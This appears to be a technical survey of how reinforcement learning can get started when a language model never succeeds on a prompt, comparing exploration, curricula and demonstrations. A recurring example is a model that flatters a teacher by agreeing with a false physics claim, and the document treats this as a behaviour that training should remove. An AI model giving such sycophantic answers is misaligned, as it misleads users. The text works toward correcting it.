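At 500 tokens per answer, the last row means generating about 1.5 billion tokens for a single prompt. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) says that drawing more samples can significantly improve training but is expensive and often impractical at scale.

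A larger group also weakens the update that GRPO makes from a single success. The multiplier on that update is close to 1/√G, where G is the group size, so it falls from 0.33 in a group of eight to 0.018 in a group of 2,995. The update is one eighteenth the size even though the developer has generated 374 times as many answers. Stopping at the first success, or training on it with only a few of the failures, would limit this reduction, but the developer would still have to generate many answers to find a success.

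### Making the samples more varied

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to change how the model samples. Suppose the hot-water prompt has only three possible answers: warm agreement, with probability 0.90; agreement with a caveat, with probability 0.0999; and the honest answer that the teacher is wrong, with probability 0.0001. Each answer has a raw score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The temperature is a constant that divides every score, so raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Raising it from 1 to 2 would increase the honest answer's probability to 0.0078 and cut the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it from about 30,000 to about 380.

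Raising the temperature works less well for real answers, because the model chooses hundreds of tokens in turn and the temperature affects every choice. Suppose the only sensible next token has a probability of 0.999, and a thousand nonsensical tokens share the rest equally. At a temperature of 2, the nonsensical tokens would together have a probability of about one half. The answer would soon become incoherent, whatever it was going to say about the teacher.

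An entropy bonus encourages variety by adding a multiple of the model's entropy, H = −Σ π log π, to the training objective. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. The bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so it acts before the first success, but it also doesn't favour the desired answer over any other. In the three-answer example, one unit gradient step on entropy, applied to the raw scores, raises the probability of the caveated agreement from 0.0999 to 0.142, but that of the honest answer only from 0.0001 to 0.000116. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) adds that maximizing entropy is harder to do safely in language models than in conventional reinforcement learning, because of their large vocabularies and long answers.

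Some methods add the entropy of each token to its advantage instead. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) points out that one such bonus softens the penalty where the model was uncertain but does nothing extra to correct confident decisions in failed answers. A model that always sides with the teacher is probably confident when it decides to agree. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) targets uncertain sentence boundaries, where it learns which tokens to promote so that the next sentence goes in a different direction.

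*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) reports the most direct test with results that favour exploration on prompts with no successes. Its method adds random noise to the model's parameters before sampling and learns during training how much noise each parameter should receive. This noise can change the order of tokens by probability, which adjusting the temperature cannot do. The best version, C3PO, makes four noisy copies of the model, samples four answers from each and computes advantages over all 16.

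They paired each method with an ordinary GRPO run and compared the two prompt by prompt. A method "rescued" a prompt if it produced at least one correct answer where GRPO produced none, and "lost" a prompt in the opposite case. C3PO and another version that used several noisy copies rescued more prompts than they lost throughout training. Entropy regularization and a method that raises the temperature when entropy collapses did not. The higher temperature often produced text with no identifiable answer, while entropy regularization produced readable answers that were mostly wrong. Qu and colleagues similarly found that an entropy bonus barely changed the share of hard problems with no correct sample.

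C3PO modestly outperformed GRPO in average accuracy on mathematics, scoring 44.0% against 43.0% with a 7B Olmo model and 46.9% against 45.4% with a 7B Qwen model. The paired runs have drifted apart by late in training, so a positive balance of rescued prompts at that stage may partly reflect a better model rather than a better search. The search also started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on about two million examples with answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. With ten times the noise variance, C3PO's training collapsed and its score fell to zero.

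### Getting more from rare successes

Looser clipping helps only once the model has produced a successful answer. When GRPO makes several updates from one batch, it stops raising a token's probability once the ratio of new to old exceeds a limit, commonly 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach only about 0.012 in that round. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28, which lets the probability of rare tokens in good answers rise faster. An all-fail group has no answer with a positive advantage, so the higher limit has no effect on it. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that looser clipping also has no effect when every update uses fresh samples, since the ratio is then always 1.

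Novelty rewards could in principle act earlier, because a failed answer can be novel. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, measure novelty with two small networks that take the language model's internal activations as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output. The predictions are worse for unfamiliar kinds of answer, so the prediction error serves as the novelty bonus. When they gave the bonus to every answer, training became unstable because the model could get reward by writing what they call "novel garbage". They therefore give it only to correct answers, so an all-fail group receives none. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other measures of novelty, including bonuses for rarely tried outcomes and comparisons of meaning using text embeddings.

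Even when restricted to correct answers, adding the bonus directly to DAPO slightly reduced mathematical accuracy and pushed scores on general benchmarks below those of the model before training. Punjwani and Goldblum attribute the damage to the narrow reward, which checks mathematics and so can't detect the loss of other abilities. They instead train a separate explorer with the bonus, keep its shortest correct answer to each problem, fine-tune a student model on up to 500 of those answers per round and then train the student without any bonus. The student outperformed a model trained with DAPO for four times as many steps. The same method would suit alignment training, because a developer would not want to deploy a model that had been rewarded for strangeness. However, the explorer would still have to find a correct answer by itself.

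Another group of methods changes the objective. Ordinary training maximizes p, while a pass@k objective maximizes the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p. For k = 8, this factor is 7.9 at p = 0.001 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, so the objective shifts weight from prompts the model often gets right to prompts it rarely gets right. But if every sample in a group has failed, every set of k drawn from it has failed too.

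*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this further by aiming to maximize log p, the objective that supervised learning would use. The gradient of log p is an infinite sum of pass@k gradients:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

A finite group can estimate only the first terms, though larger groups can estimate more. The algorithm, MaxRL, changes one line of code to divide each advantage by the group's average reward instead of by the standard deviation. The multiplier on the difference between the mean directions of successes and failures then becomes 1 − k/G, where k is now the number of successes in the group.

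| Successes among eight | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

MaxRL thus gives more than twice as much weight as GRPO to a lone success, and less weight to prompts the model has nearly mastered. The first row is zero by definition, and according to the paper, a prompt with no successes contributes no gradient. At p = 0.001 and eight samples, MaxRL's average multiplier is about 0.007, compared with 0.0026 for GRPO, so such a prompt still has very little influence.

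The experiments support MaxRL as a way to exploit rare successes. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and solved a larger share of the training problems at least once. In a maze task, MaxRL with four samples per maze outperformed a plain policy-gradient method with 128. But the maze model first received brief supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed.

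### Switching to another strategy

An all-fail group may also mean that the model keeps using the wrong approach. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, argue that a language model has several ways to solve mathematics problems but tends to use the same one each time it answers a given problem. If that one is wrong, more samples repeat the same mistake. In one of their examples, two people each choose one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The failed answer counts only the case where both choose 2, giving 1/36. An answer that breaks the problem into cases also counts the 25 pairs of odd primes and gets the correct result, 13/18.

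To find the available strategies, the researchers clustered answers from Qwen2.5 models by their internal activations and merged clusters that followed similar procedures. This gave seven candidates. They kept a candidate only if both worked examples and a short written instruction reliably moved new answers towards its clusters, while placebo instructions of the same length did not. Five passed:

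- breaking the problem into steps
- setting up equations
- applying a known formula
- working backwards from the answer
- changing one condition to see what depends on it

They then compared different ways of using the same additional budget on problems where the first group of answers had all failed. The best alternative strategy succeeded on substantially more of these problems than sampling more ordinary answers or instructing the model to use its usual strategy. This is good evidence that some uniform failures come from a narrow choice of approach. However, the result overstates what training could achieve, because the researchers chose the best alternative for each problem by its measured success rate, which a training algorithm would not know in advance.

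Their training method, Problem-Strategy Rollout Allocation (PSRA), has to discover useful strategies as it goes. It works as follows:

1. It draws two samples from the plain prompt and two from each of the five strategy prompts, 12 in all.
2. It estimates the success rate of each version of the prompt from these samples, from how well each strategy has worked so far, and from a prediction of which approaches the samples have missed.
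3. It spends an average of ten more samples per problem wherever they are most likely to turn a unanimous group into a mixed one.
4. It computes advantages only among answers to the same version of the prompt and discards groups that remain unanimous.
5. It uses the answers to the strategy prompts to update the model's behaviour on the plain prompt, so that the model learns to use the strategy without the instruction.

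The last step needs a correction because the answers came from a different prompt. PSRA weights each answer by its probability under the plain prompt divided by its probability under the strategy prompt, and keeps the weight between ½ and 2. Without the lower limit, an answer the model would almost never give under the plain prompt would have almost no influence, and the original problem would return. A smaller term also trains the model on the strategy prompt. Cui and colleagues added it because ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes made the model stop responding to an instruction before it had adopted the strategy on its own.

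Models trained with PSRA solved 26% of the held-out problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, compared with 17% for GRPO and 19% for a version with five generic reasoning prompts chosen without looking at the model. In 73% of the problems they solved, the first correct answer used a strategy other than the original model's usual one. On Qwen2.5-7B, PSRA averaged 36.9% accuracy across the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6% for GRPO at the same sampling budget. The allocation of samples mattered, since distributing the ten extra samples at random gave 35.6%, slightly worse than the 35.9% from not drawing them.

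PSRA is less suited to the hardest prompts than these results suggest. If all 12 initial samples fail, its formula puts the next sample's chance of success at about 3%, leaving aside what it has learned about particular strategies. If three of the ten samples from the other versions of the prompt had succeeded, the figure would be 21%. The extra samples therefore tend to go to problems where something has already worked. The training configuration also labels the problems "pass@8 mixed", which suggests that the researchers had removed those that the original model failed on all eight attempts. About three quarters of the held-out failures remained unsolved.

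For the hot-water prompt, a comparable change of strategy would be to tell the model to weigh the evidence before considering who made the claim. A developer can use a few dozen samples to find out whether that produces an honest answer, which takes far less compute than drawing thousands of samples from the plain prompt.

### Learning from the failures

Some methods treat uniform failure as information about what to avoid. In RL-ZVP, the method that Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) propose in *No Prompt Left Behind*, every token in an all-fail group receives a negative advantage:

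A_t = −α × (highest entropy of any token in the answer − entropy of token t)

where α sets the overall strength. The model thus receives the largest penalties where it was most certain and the smallest where it was considering several continuations. If it always opens its reply to the hot-water prompt with a confident "Yes", that word receives close to the maximum penalty.

RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.84 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and by 5.15 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. On most benchmarks, it also beat two methods that filter out unanimous groups, even when those methods used three to five times as many samples. But RL-ZVP also trains on groups in which every answer is correct, which it rewards, so these comparisons do not show how much the failures contributed.

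As with constant penalties, the probability taken from a failed answer goes mostly to other failures. In the three-answer example, a unit gradient step against the warm agreement lowers its raw score by 0.1 and raises each other score by that answer's own probability:

| Answer | Before | After a step against warm agreement | After a step against caveated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 0.90 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
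| Agrees with a caveat | 0.0999 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| Says the teacher is wrong | 0.0001 | 0.000108 | 0.000044 |

The caveated answer is penalized less often, but each penalty more than halves the chance of honesty, so on average the honest answer gains almost nothing. In a real model, different answers share parameters, so a penalty on one flattering answer may also weaken others like it. That could help, but the penalty itself does not indicate that honesty is the alternative.

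One version of the MaxRL formula would allow learning from such groups, because it subtracts the average direction of all samples even when none succeeds, which makes every failed sample less likely. MaxRL omits that term because training worked better without it.

Failed answers can also contain good reasoning. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade individual steps in answers to 500 mathematics problems, without showing it whether the final answers were right. It graded 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers as correct, and a penalty on the whole answer would discourage those steps too. The paper's alternative penalizes tokens more heavily where the trained model has become more confident than its starting version. A signal from unanimous groups would be useful because 58.77% of the training steps in one of the paper's GRPO runs had no reward variance, and that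 share rose during training.

Contrasting failures with successes has firmer theoretical support. Sarangi and Sinha (2026) prove in *Learning from Failures* that, for single-decision problems, adding this contrast to training on successes can improve the result if the contrast is strong enough and the successes carry enough weight. Their analysis ignores sampling error and assumes a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, so it applies once a developer has an honest answer to compare with the flattering ones.

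Partial credit, like other graded rewards, avoids some of these problems by giving different scores to different failures. Liu and colleagues break hard mathematics problems into sub-questions with checkable answers, and reward a model for each correct answer if all the earlier ones are also correct. This stage of their method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO. However, the sub-questions also appear in the prompt, so they guide the model as well as measure its progress.

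### Exploration in preference training

In online preference training, the model keeps generating new pairs of answers for a judge, either a person or a reward model, to compare. Li, Oh and Li (2025) observe in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that standard methods rely on the model's own randomness to make the pairs informative. If the model is very unlikely to generate the best answer, the judge may never see it. Researchers have tried to fix this by training the reward model to be optimistic, with a bonus for giving high scores to little-tested answers.

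Li and colleagues prove that a common form of this bonus does not work as intended. The bonus raises the reward that the best policy could earn while staying close to a reference model, usually the model before training. The easiest way to do this is to raise the scores of answers the reference model already gives. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged, and with several related penalties it favours common answers. For a model that always agrees with the physics teacher, the bonus would either do nothing or encourage more agreement.

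Their replacement more strongly encourages answers that the reference model rarely produces. In their experiments, the model sampled more of these answers and generally aligned better with preferences than without a bonus. The bonus can take effect before the first success. But an honest correction and nonsense may be equally rare under the reference model, so the search still depends on a judge to distinguish them.

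*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases its bonus on past comparisons instead. The method represents each pair of answers by ψ, the difference between the model's internal activations on the two, and collects past differences in a matrix V. The bonus is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), which is large when a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs did not. An honest answer paired with a flattering one would probably receive a large bonus the first time it appeared. But to save computation, the practical version calculates the bonus only on answers the model has already generated. Until one of those answers is honest, the bonus can only favour unfamiliar ways of agreeing with the teacher.

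## The case for starting with easier prompts

A developer can also change the prompts instead of the sampling. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a curriculum as an indirect form of exploration because it gives the model problems of suitable difficulty at each stage. Skills learned on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds may help it succeed on prompts where it had always failed.

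Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The model then succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. On a two-step version it succeeds a quarter of the time, so ordinary training works. If that training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step task 35% of the time, and only 3% of groups will contain no success. The improvement carries over only if the ten-step task requires nothing beyond what the model learns from the two-step version.

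Three methods put this idea into practice. Difficulty ordering sorts existing prompts and trains on the easier ones first. Easier-instance mixing adds simpler versions of the same task and samples from the full mix throughout training. When no suitable problems exist, a model can generate ones of intermediate difficulty. Revealing part of a solution also makes a prompt easier, but that is a form of guidance.

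### Mixing in easier instances

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) provides the clearest test of mixing. It uses a puzzle based on a star graph, which has a central node with several branches. The prompt lists the connections between nodes and names the tip of one branch, and the model must give the path from the centre to that tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, started with a success rate of zero on the hard version, which has ten branches of length ten.

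They ruled out demonstrations and tried four methods on the hard graphs alone. All four left the success rate at zero.

| Method | What it changes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Plain reinforcement learning: GRPO without the division by σ | Every reward was zero |
| VinePPO | Finer credit assignment: scores each step by how much it changes the success rate of fresh continuations | No continuation succeeded, so every step scored zero |
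| Progress Rewards | Denser rewards: scores each step by how often another model, the prover, succeeds before and after it | The prover never succeeded either |
| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Diversity: aims for at least one success among N samples | Large penalties on failures drove the model to repeat characters; a stronger drift penalty stopped this, but the model still learned nothing |

All four methods solved graphs with three branches of length three, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, so their failure on the hard graphs was not simply due to broken implementations. Prakash and Buvanesh also gave Progress Rewards stronger provers that could solve most of the hard graphs. At least half of the steps then received a nonzero score, but the model still failed and often produced repetitive text. The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the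 model being trained. A training signal is therefore not enough if it rewards steps that the model can't build on.

Plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs, reaching about 85%, when half the training data consisted of easier graphs with five branches of length five. A model trained only on the easier graphs reached about 65% on the hard ones, despite never seeing them in training. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on easier graphs, and the hard graphs became useful once the model could sometimes solve them.

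Very easy graphs did not help. When the easy graphs had two branches of length five, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When they had five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. An equal mix of all four types worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh advise developers to include every easier version they have instead of searching for the right difficulty.

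This is strong evidence about one synthetic task and one small model. When Prakash and Buvanesh first posted the study in September 2025, they noted that they had not yet explored other tasks. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) found that a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also started with no successes. It solved none of 50 graphs with 25 branches, with 16 attempts at each. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would have solved about 24 of them. The paper attributes the failure to a strong habit of following the wrong branch, so it resembles habitual flattery more closely than a missing mathematical skill would.

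### Easier is not enough

A test on programming puzzles separates difficulty from relevance. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built puzzles in which a program must accept or reject robots based on the coloured tape they carry. In the target family, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

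The researchers first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target. One intermediate family, like the target, involved matching colour patterns, and after training on it the model mastered the target almost completely. The other treated the colours as binary digits and asked whether the resulting number was large enough. After training on that family, the model's success rate on the target levelled off at a low value. So an intermediate problem has to exercise the skill that the hard problem needs.

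Sun and colleagues also got learning started without easier puzzles by first rewarding the model for each test case its program passed, then switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but the rate then jumped to nearly 100%. This is consistent with the failure of denser rewards in the graph study, where step scores were zero unless some continuation reached a full solution. A program can earn partial credit by passing some tests even if it fails others. On a harder family of puzzles, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero even with partial credit.

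An ordinary dataset mixes easy and hard problems, but nobody has chosen the easy ones to teach what the hard ones need. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured how much training on such a mix helps with the hardest problems. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They then trained it with GRPO on the full set for 1,200 steps. The share of the 147 that it could solve within eight attempts rose from about 2% to about 24% in the first 400 steps and then stopped rising, leaving more than three quarters unsolved at the end.

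### Generating the intermediate problems

Often a developer has the hard problems but no easier versions of them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, trained a model to write its own. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher writes sets of 64 mathematics problems with answers, without seeing the hard problems.
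2. Copies of the student train on each set for ten steps.
3. The teacher's reward for a set is the resulting rise in the student's accuracy on a sample of the hard problems.
4. When the average rise exceeds one percentage point, the best set is kept and an improved student becomes the new starting point.

The hard problems were those the original model failed in all 128 attempts. The researchers used half for training and half for testing. After running SOAR, they trained fresh students on the hard training problems and the 128 to 256 problems that SOAR had kept. The table shows the share of test problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, for two collections of competition problems.

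| Training data | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems plus SOAR's problems | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard problems plus 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Hard problems plus the full MATH training set | 22.0% | 16.2% |

SOAR's problems roughly doubled the score from training on hard MATH problems alone. Quadrupling the samples per hard problem raised that score only to 12.4%. Even with SOAR's problems, only 1.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.3% before training. The first row also shows that the original model could sometimes solve many of the hard problems, since fresh samples solved some that 128 earlier samples had not.

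Randomly selected MATH problems worked about as well as the ones SOAR generated, so the generator is mainly useful when no collection like MATH exists. Each run also takes 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours.

Rewarding teachers for student progress seems to matter. Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers to write problems of moderate difficulty, a common goal in earlier work. Students given those problems reached 14.1% on MATH, and one of the three teachers produced problems that led to little or no improvement. These teachers' problems were much less varied, though more of their answers were correct (55% against 33% for the problems SOAR kept). In mathematics, a coherent question apparently helped even when its reference answer was wrong. That may not hold for alignment, where a wrong label could reward the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

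*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) generates easier problems for a specific hard one. Its teacher receives the hard problem with a verified solution and writes two or three easier problems that together teach the necessary skills. The method tests these by putting them in the prompt with their solutions and checking whether a model can then solve the original. This check is more direct than SOAR's, but someone must already have solved the hard problem.

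Generators can also drift towards problems that are too hard. *Question Begets Question* (2026) compared starting points for writing new competition problems. When the new problems were variants of ones the model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, the model kept improving until the end of training. With variants of problems it solved only 1 to 7 times, performance peaked midway, then declined, because more groups had no variation in reward. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) guards against this by discarding any generated problem that the model solves in none or all of eight attempts.

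### Does the order matter?

The graph study mixed all difficulties from the start, and the evidence that a strict order would do better is weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. They sort problems by how many samples the model needs before its first success, up to 256, and choose a range of difficulties to train on. If unsolved problems dominate, they widen the range to include easier ones. After three rounds, with the problems re-sorted for each, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than before training, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. But they also fine-tune the model on a small number of worked solutions from a teacher, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of difficulty.

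Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect better in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, although their problems did not have a zero success rate. They generated 1,012 chains of easy, medium and hard programming problems and compared them with a set of unrelated problems of matching difficulty. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, and the hard one is to find the smallest sector containing every bearing from each point in a network. With an easy-to-hard schedule, the chains helped Qwen3-8B solve more of the medium and hard training problems, but gains on separate benchmarks were marginal.

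In another experiment, they found that easy-to-hard training learned quickly but tended to do worse on harder tests. Starting with medium problems gave more balanced results, and starting with the hardest made results vary widely between runs. They suggest that training on easy problems uses up the variety in the model's answers before it reaches the hard ones. Qu and colleagues similarly warn that a model can sharpen on easy problems while it stops improving on hard ones.

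Sundaram and colleagues found that the better schedule depended on the dataset. On MATH, training on easier problems first worked better than mixing them with hard ones. On HARP and OlympiadBench, starting with easier problems led to an early jump and then a collapse, while mixing remained stable. A developer who can run only one schedule therefore has more reason to mix.

### An easier version of an alignment prompt

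In mathematics, an easier problem can be just a shorter one. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this approach, in which a long task is split into blocks short enough for the model to handle reliably. The model then doesn't need an initial success on the whole task. But every block must be a valid problem that the checker can score, and an honest reply about hot water is harder to divide this way.

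A developer could instead change what makes honesty difficult:

| Easier version | Must the model still reject a claim put to it? |
|---|---|
| Less social pressure: a fellow student makes the claim, not a teacher | Yes |
| A shorter conversation: the user defends the claim once, not over several turns | Yes |
| A plainer false claim: the teacher said that ice sinks in water | Yes |
| No claim: the user asks whether hot water always freezes faster | No |

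The question with no claim resembles the very easy graphs because the model can answer it from memory and learn nothing about disagreeing. The other versions still require the same skill as the original prompt. They should appear alongside prompts in which the teacher is right. Otherwise, the model could earn full reward by contradicting every teacher, much as the model trained on graphs learned to explore only two branches.

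Developers can't reliably guess which version of a prompt is easier. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, a bare statement of the wrong answer led to sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. Removing the teacher and simply asserting the claim might therefore make the hot-water prompt harder. Authority had more effect than social consensus in a single message, but less under repeated pressure. A developer should measure the model's success rate on each version before calling one easier.

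Skills may also transfer unevenly between versions. The training by Mohsin and colleagues carried over well to prompts that merely suggest a wrong answer, but when a user challenged the model's answer, it reduced the model's tendency to give in by only 0 to 4 points. Training on short conversations might therefore do little for long ones.

The closest test of a curriculum for alignment is *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which applies difficulty ordering to DPO. It ranks pairs of answers using the model's own preference between them, starts with the easy pairs and gradually adds harder ones. The paper reports a harmful response rate 13.6 points lower on prompts unlike the training data and a jailbreak success rate 16.5 points lower. But each pair already contains a preferred answer, so the model never has to produce one itself.

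No study appears to have taken an alignment behaviour with a zero success rate, trained the model on easier versions of the prompts using only its own samples, and then tested it on the original prompts. Following the graph study's design, a developer could train one copy of the sycophantic model on the failing prompts alone, a second on those prompts plus questions that contain no claim, and a third on those prompts plus the full range of easier versions, then compare how often each copy corrects the physics teacher.

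## The case for demonstrations and other off-policy data

Exploration and easier prompts depend on the model to produce the first success itself, whereas a demonstration provides one from a person or another model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a demonstrated answer more likely from any starting point, because its update does not shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose every honest answer to the hot-water prompt begins with "No", and the model gives that token a probability of p. SFT raises the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, so it pushes hardest when p is near zero. The average reinforcement learning update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is. Razin and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that reinforcement learning's training time grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while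 SFT's grows no faster than ln(1/σ). Ignoring constants, when σ = 0.001 these formulas give a million steps for reinforcement learning and about seven for SFT.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

An SFT warm-up is a short phase of fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. It only has to make the behaviour common enough to appear in the responses sampled during reinforcement learning. If a few written corrections raised the model's honesty on the hot-water prompt from almost never to one time in ten, 57% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one honest answer, and reinforcement learning could then make the honesty reliable.

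Razin and colleagues tested this with T5-base, a small language model, on three text-generation datasets in which many prompts had low rewards that barely varied between samples. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the pretrained model was supposed to answer questions about a passage but often continued the passage instead. The researchers tried several ways to get reinforcement learning started.

| Training on NarrativeQA | Average training reward |
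|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.10 |
| Best of three higher learning rates | 0.05 |
| Best of three higher temperatures | 0.08 |
| Best of three entropy bonuses | 0.08 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.54 |

The researchers then cut the warm-up to 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples. Reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full warm-up, and far fewer prompts had a near-zero reward standard deviation. In the classification tasks where they computed exact gradients, SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on the same inputs where reinforcement learning stalled.

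This is good evidence that a warm-up can need few examples, but the models were small and none of the rewards came from human feedback. The warm-up on NarrativeQA may also have been easy, since it mainly had to make the model answer the question at all. Habitual flattery may be similarly easy to correct, because a model that agrees with the teacher may well know the facts about hot water. Teaching a missing skill would probably take more examples, and a model deliberately trained to misbehave may respond in some other way.

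### Placing outside answers among the model's own

Off-policy injection adds demonstrations during reinforcement learning instead of before it. Yan, Li and colleagues built the best-known version, LUFFY, for mathematics in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025). Each group contains seven samples from the model and one correct answer from DeepSeek-R1, so if all seven samples fail, the group still has one success. Under the GRPO formula, the expert answer then gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduces LUFFY for comparison, computes advantages this way. Yan and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation in their own runs, so their advantages are +0.875 and −0.125. In both cases, the expert answer's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as each failure's.

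The demonstration loses influence as the model improves. Without the division by σ, its advantage is (7 − j)/8 when j of the model's seven samples succeed, which is 0.375 if four succeed and zero if all seven do.

Injecting expert runs also works for tasks with many steps. *MAG* (2026) trains a model to operate websites, combining six of the model's own attempts at a task with up to two stored expert runs. Training starts with the tasks that have expert runs, and later rounds use only the model's own attempts.

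### The weighting problem

The policy-gradient formula is derived for samples the model wrote itself. The standard correction for outside text is an importance weight like the one in PSRA, which divides the model's probability of writing the answer by the actual author's. Suppose the demonstrator always writes the same honest answer about hot water, and the model would write it once in 10,000 samples. The exact weight is 0.0001, which reduces an advantage of 2.65 to 0.000265.

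As intended, the correction reproduces the average update that the model's own samples would give, but that update is tiny for a behaviour this rare. Exact weighting therefore brings back the vanishing signal that the demonstration was meant to fix.

Long answers make the problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for each of its tokens. Over 500 tokens, a ratio of 0.9 at every token gives a weight of about 10⁻²³, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 5 × 10²⁰. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) explains that the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with length.

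A developer could ignore the weight and treat the demonstration as if the model had written it. The update then resembles SFT, scaled by the advantage, with a penalty on the failures, and no longer follows the gradient of the success rate. If there is only one honest answer, the weighted and unweighted updates differ only in size. But if the model could succeed in other ways, the unweighted update keeps pulling it towards the demonstrator's wording. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives an example of the damage that omitting the correction can do. The model wrote answers with a hint in the prompt, and training treated them as answers to the prompt without the hint. The gradients grew unusually large early in training, and the reward later collapsed.

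Cao and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of updates, an update can avoid this bias and leave an optimal model unchanged only if it uses whole-answer weights or combines a drift penalty with a suitable baseline. The group's average reward, after subtracting the penalty, is one such baseline.

### How LUFFY changes the weights

LUFFY weights each token instead of the whole answer. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability of every token to 1, partly because the expert, DeepSeek-R1, splits text into tokens differently from the model they trained. The weight is then p, the model's own probability of the token, and the push on the token's raw score is proportional to p(1 − p).

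This alone did not work well. Training reinforced the expert's tokens to which the model already assigned high probability and neglected the unlikely ones, which may carry the new skill. The model's samples lost variety faster than in ordinary on-policy training, and accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off near the on-policy result. LUFFY therefore replaces the weight p with p/(p + 0.1), which changes the push to 0.1p(1 − p)/(p + 0.1)².

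| Model's probability of the expert's token | SFT | Weight p | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

LUFFY thus shifts the push from tokens the model already favours to those it seldom uses. But when a token's probability p is very small, the push is still only about 10p, so a one-in-a-million token gets a hundred-thousandth of the push that SFT would give it. For the hot-water prompt, the outcome may depend on the first word or two, because once an answer has begun with "No", the rest of an honest explanation may be quite likely.

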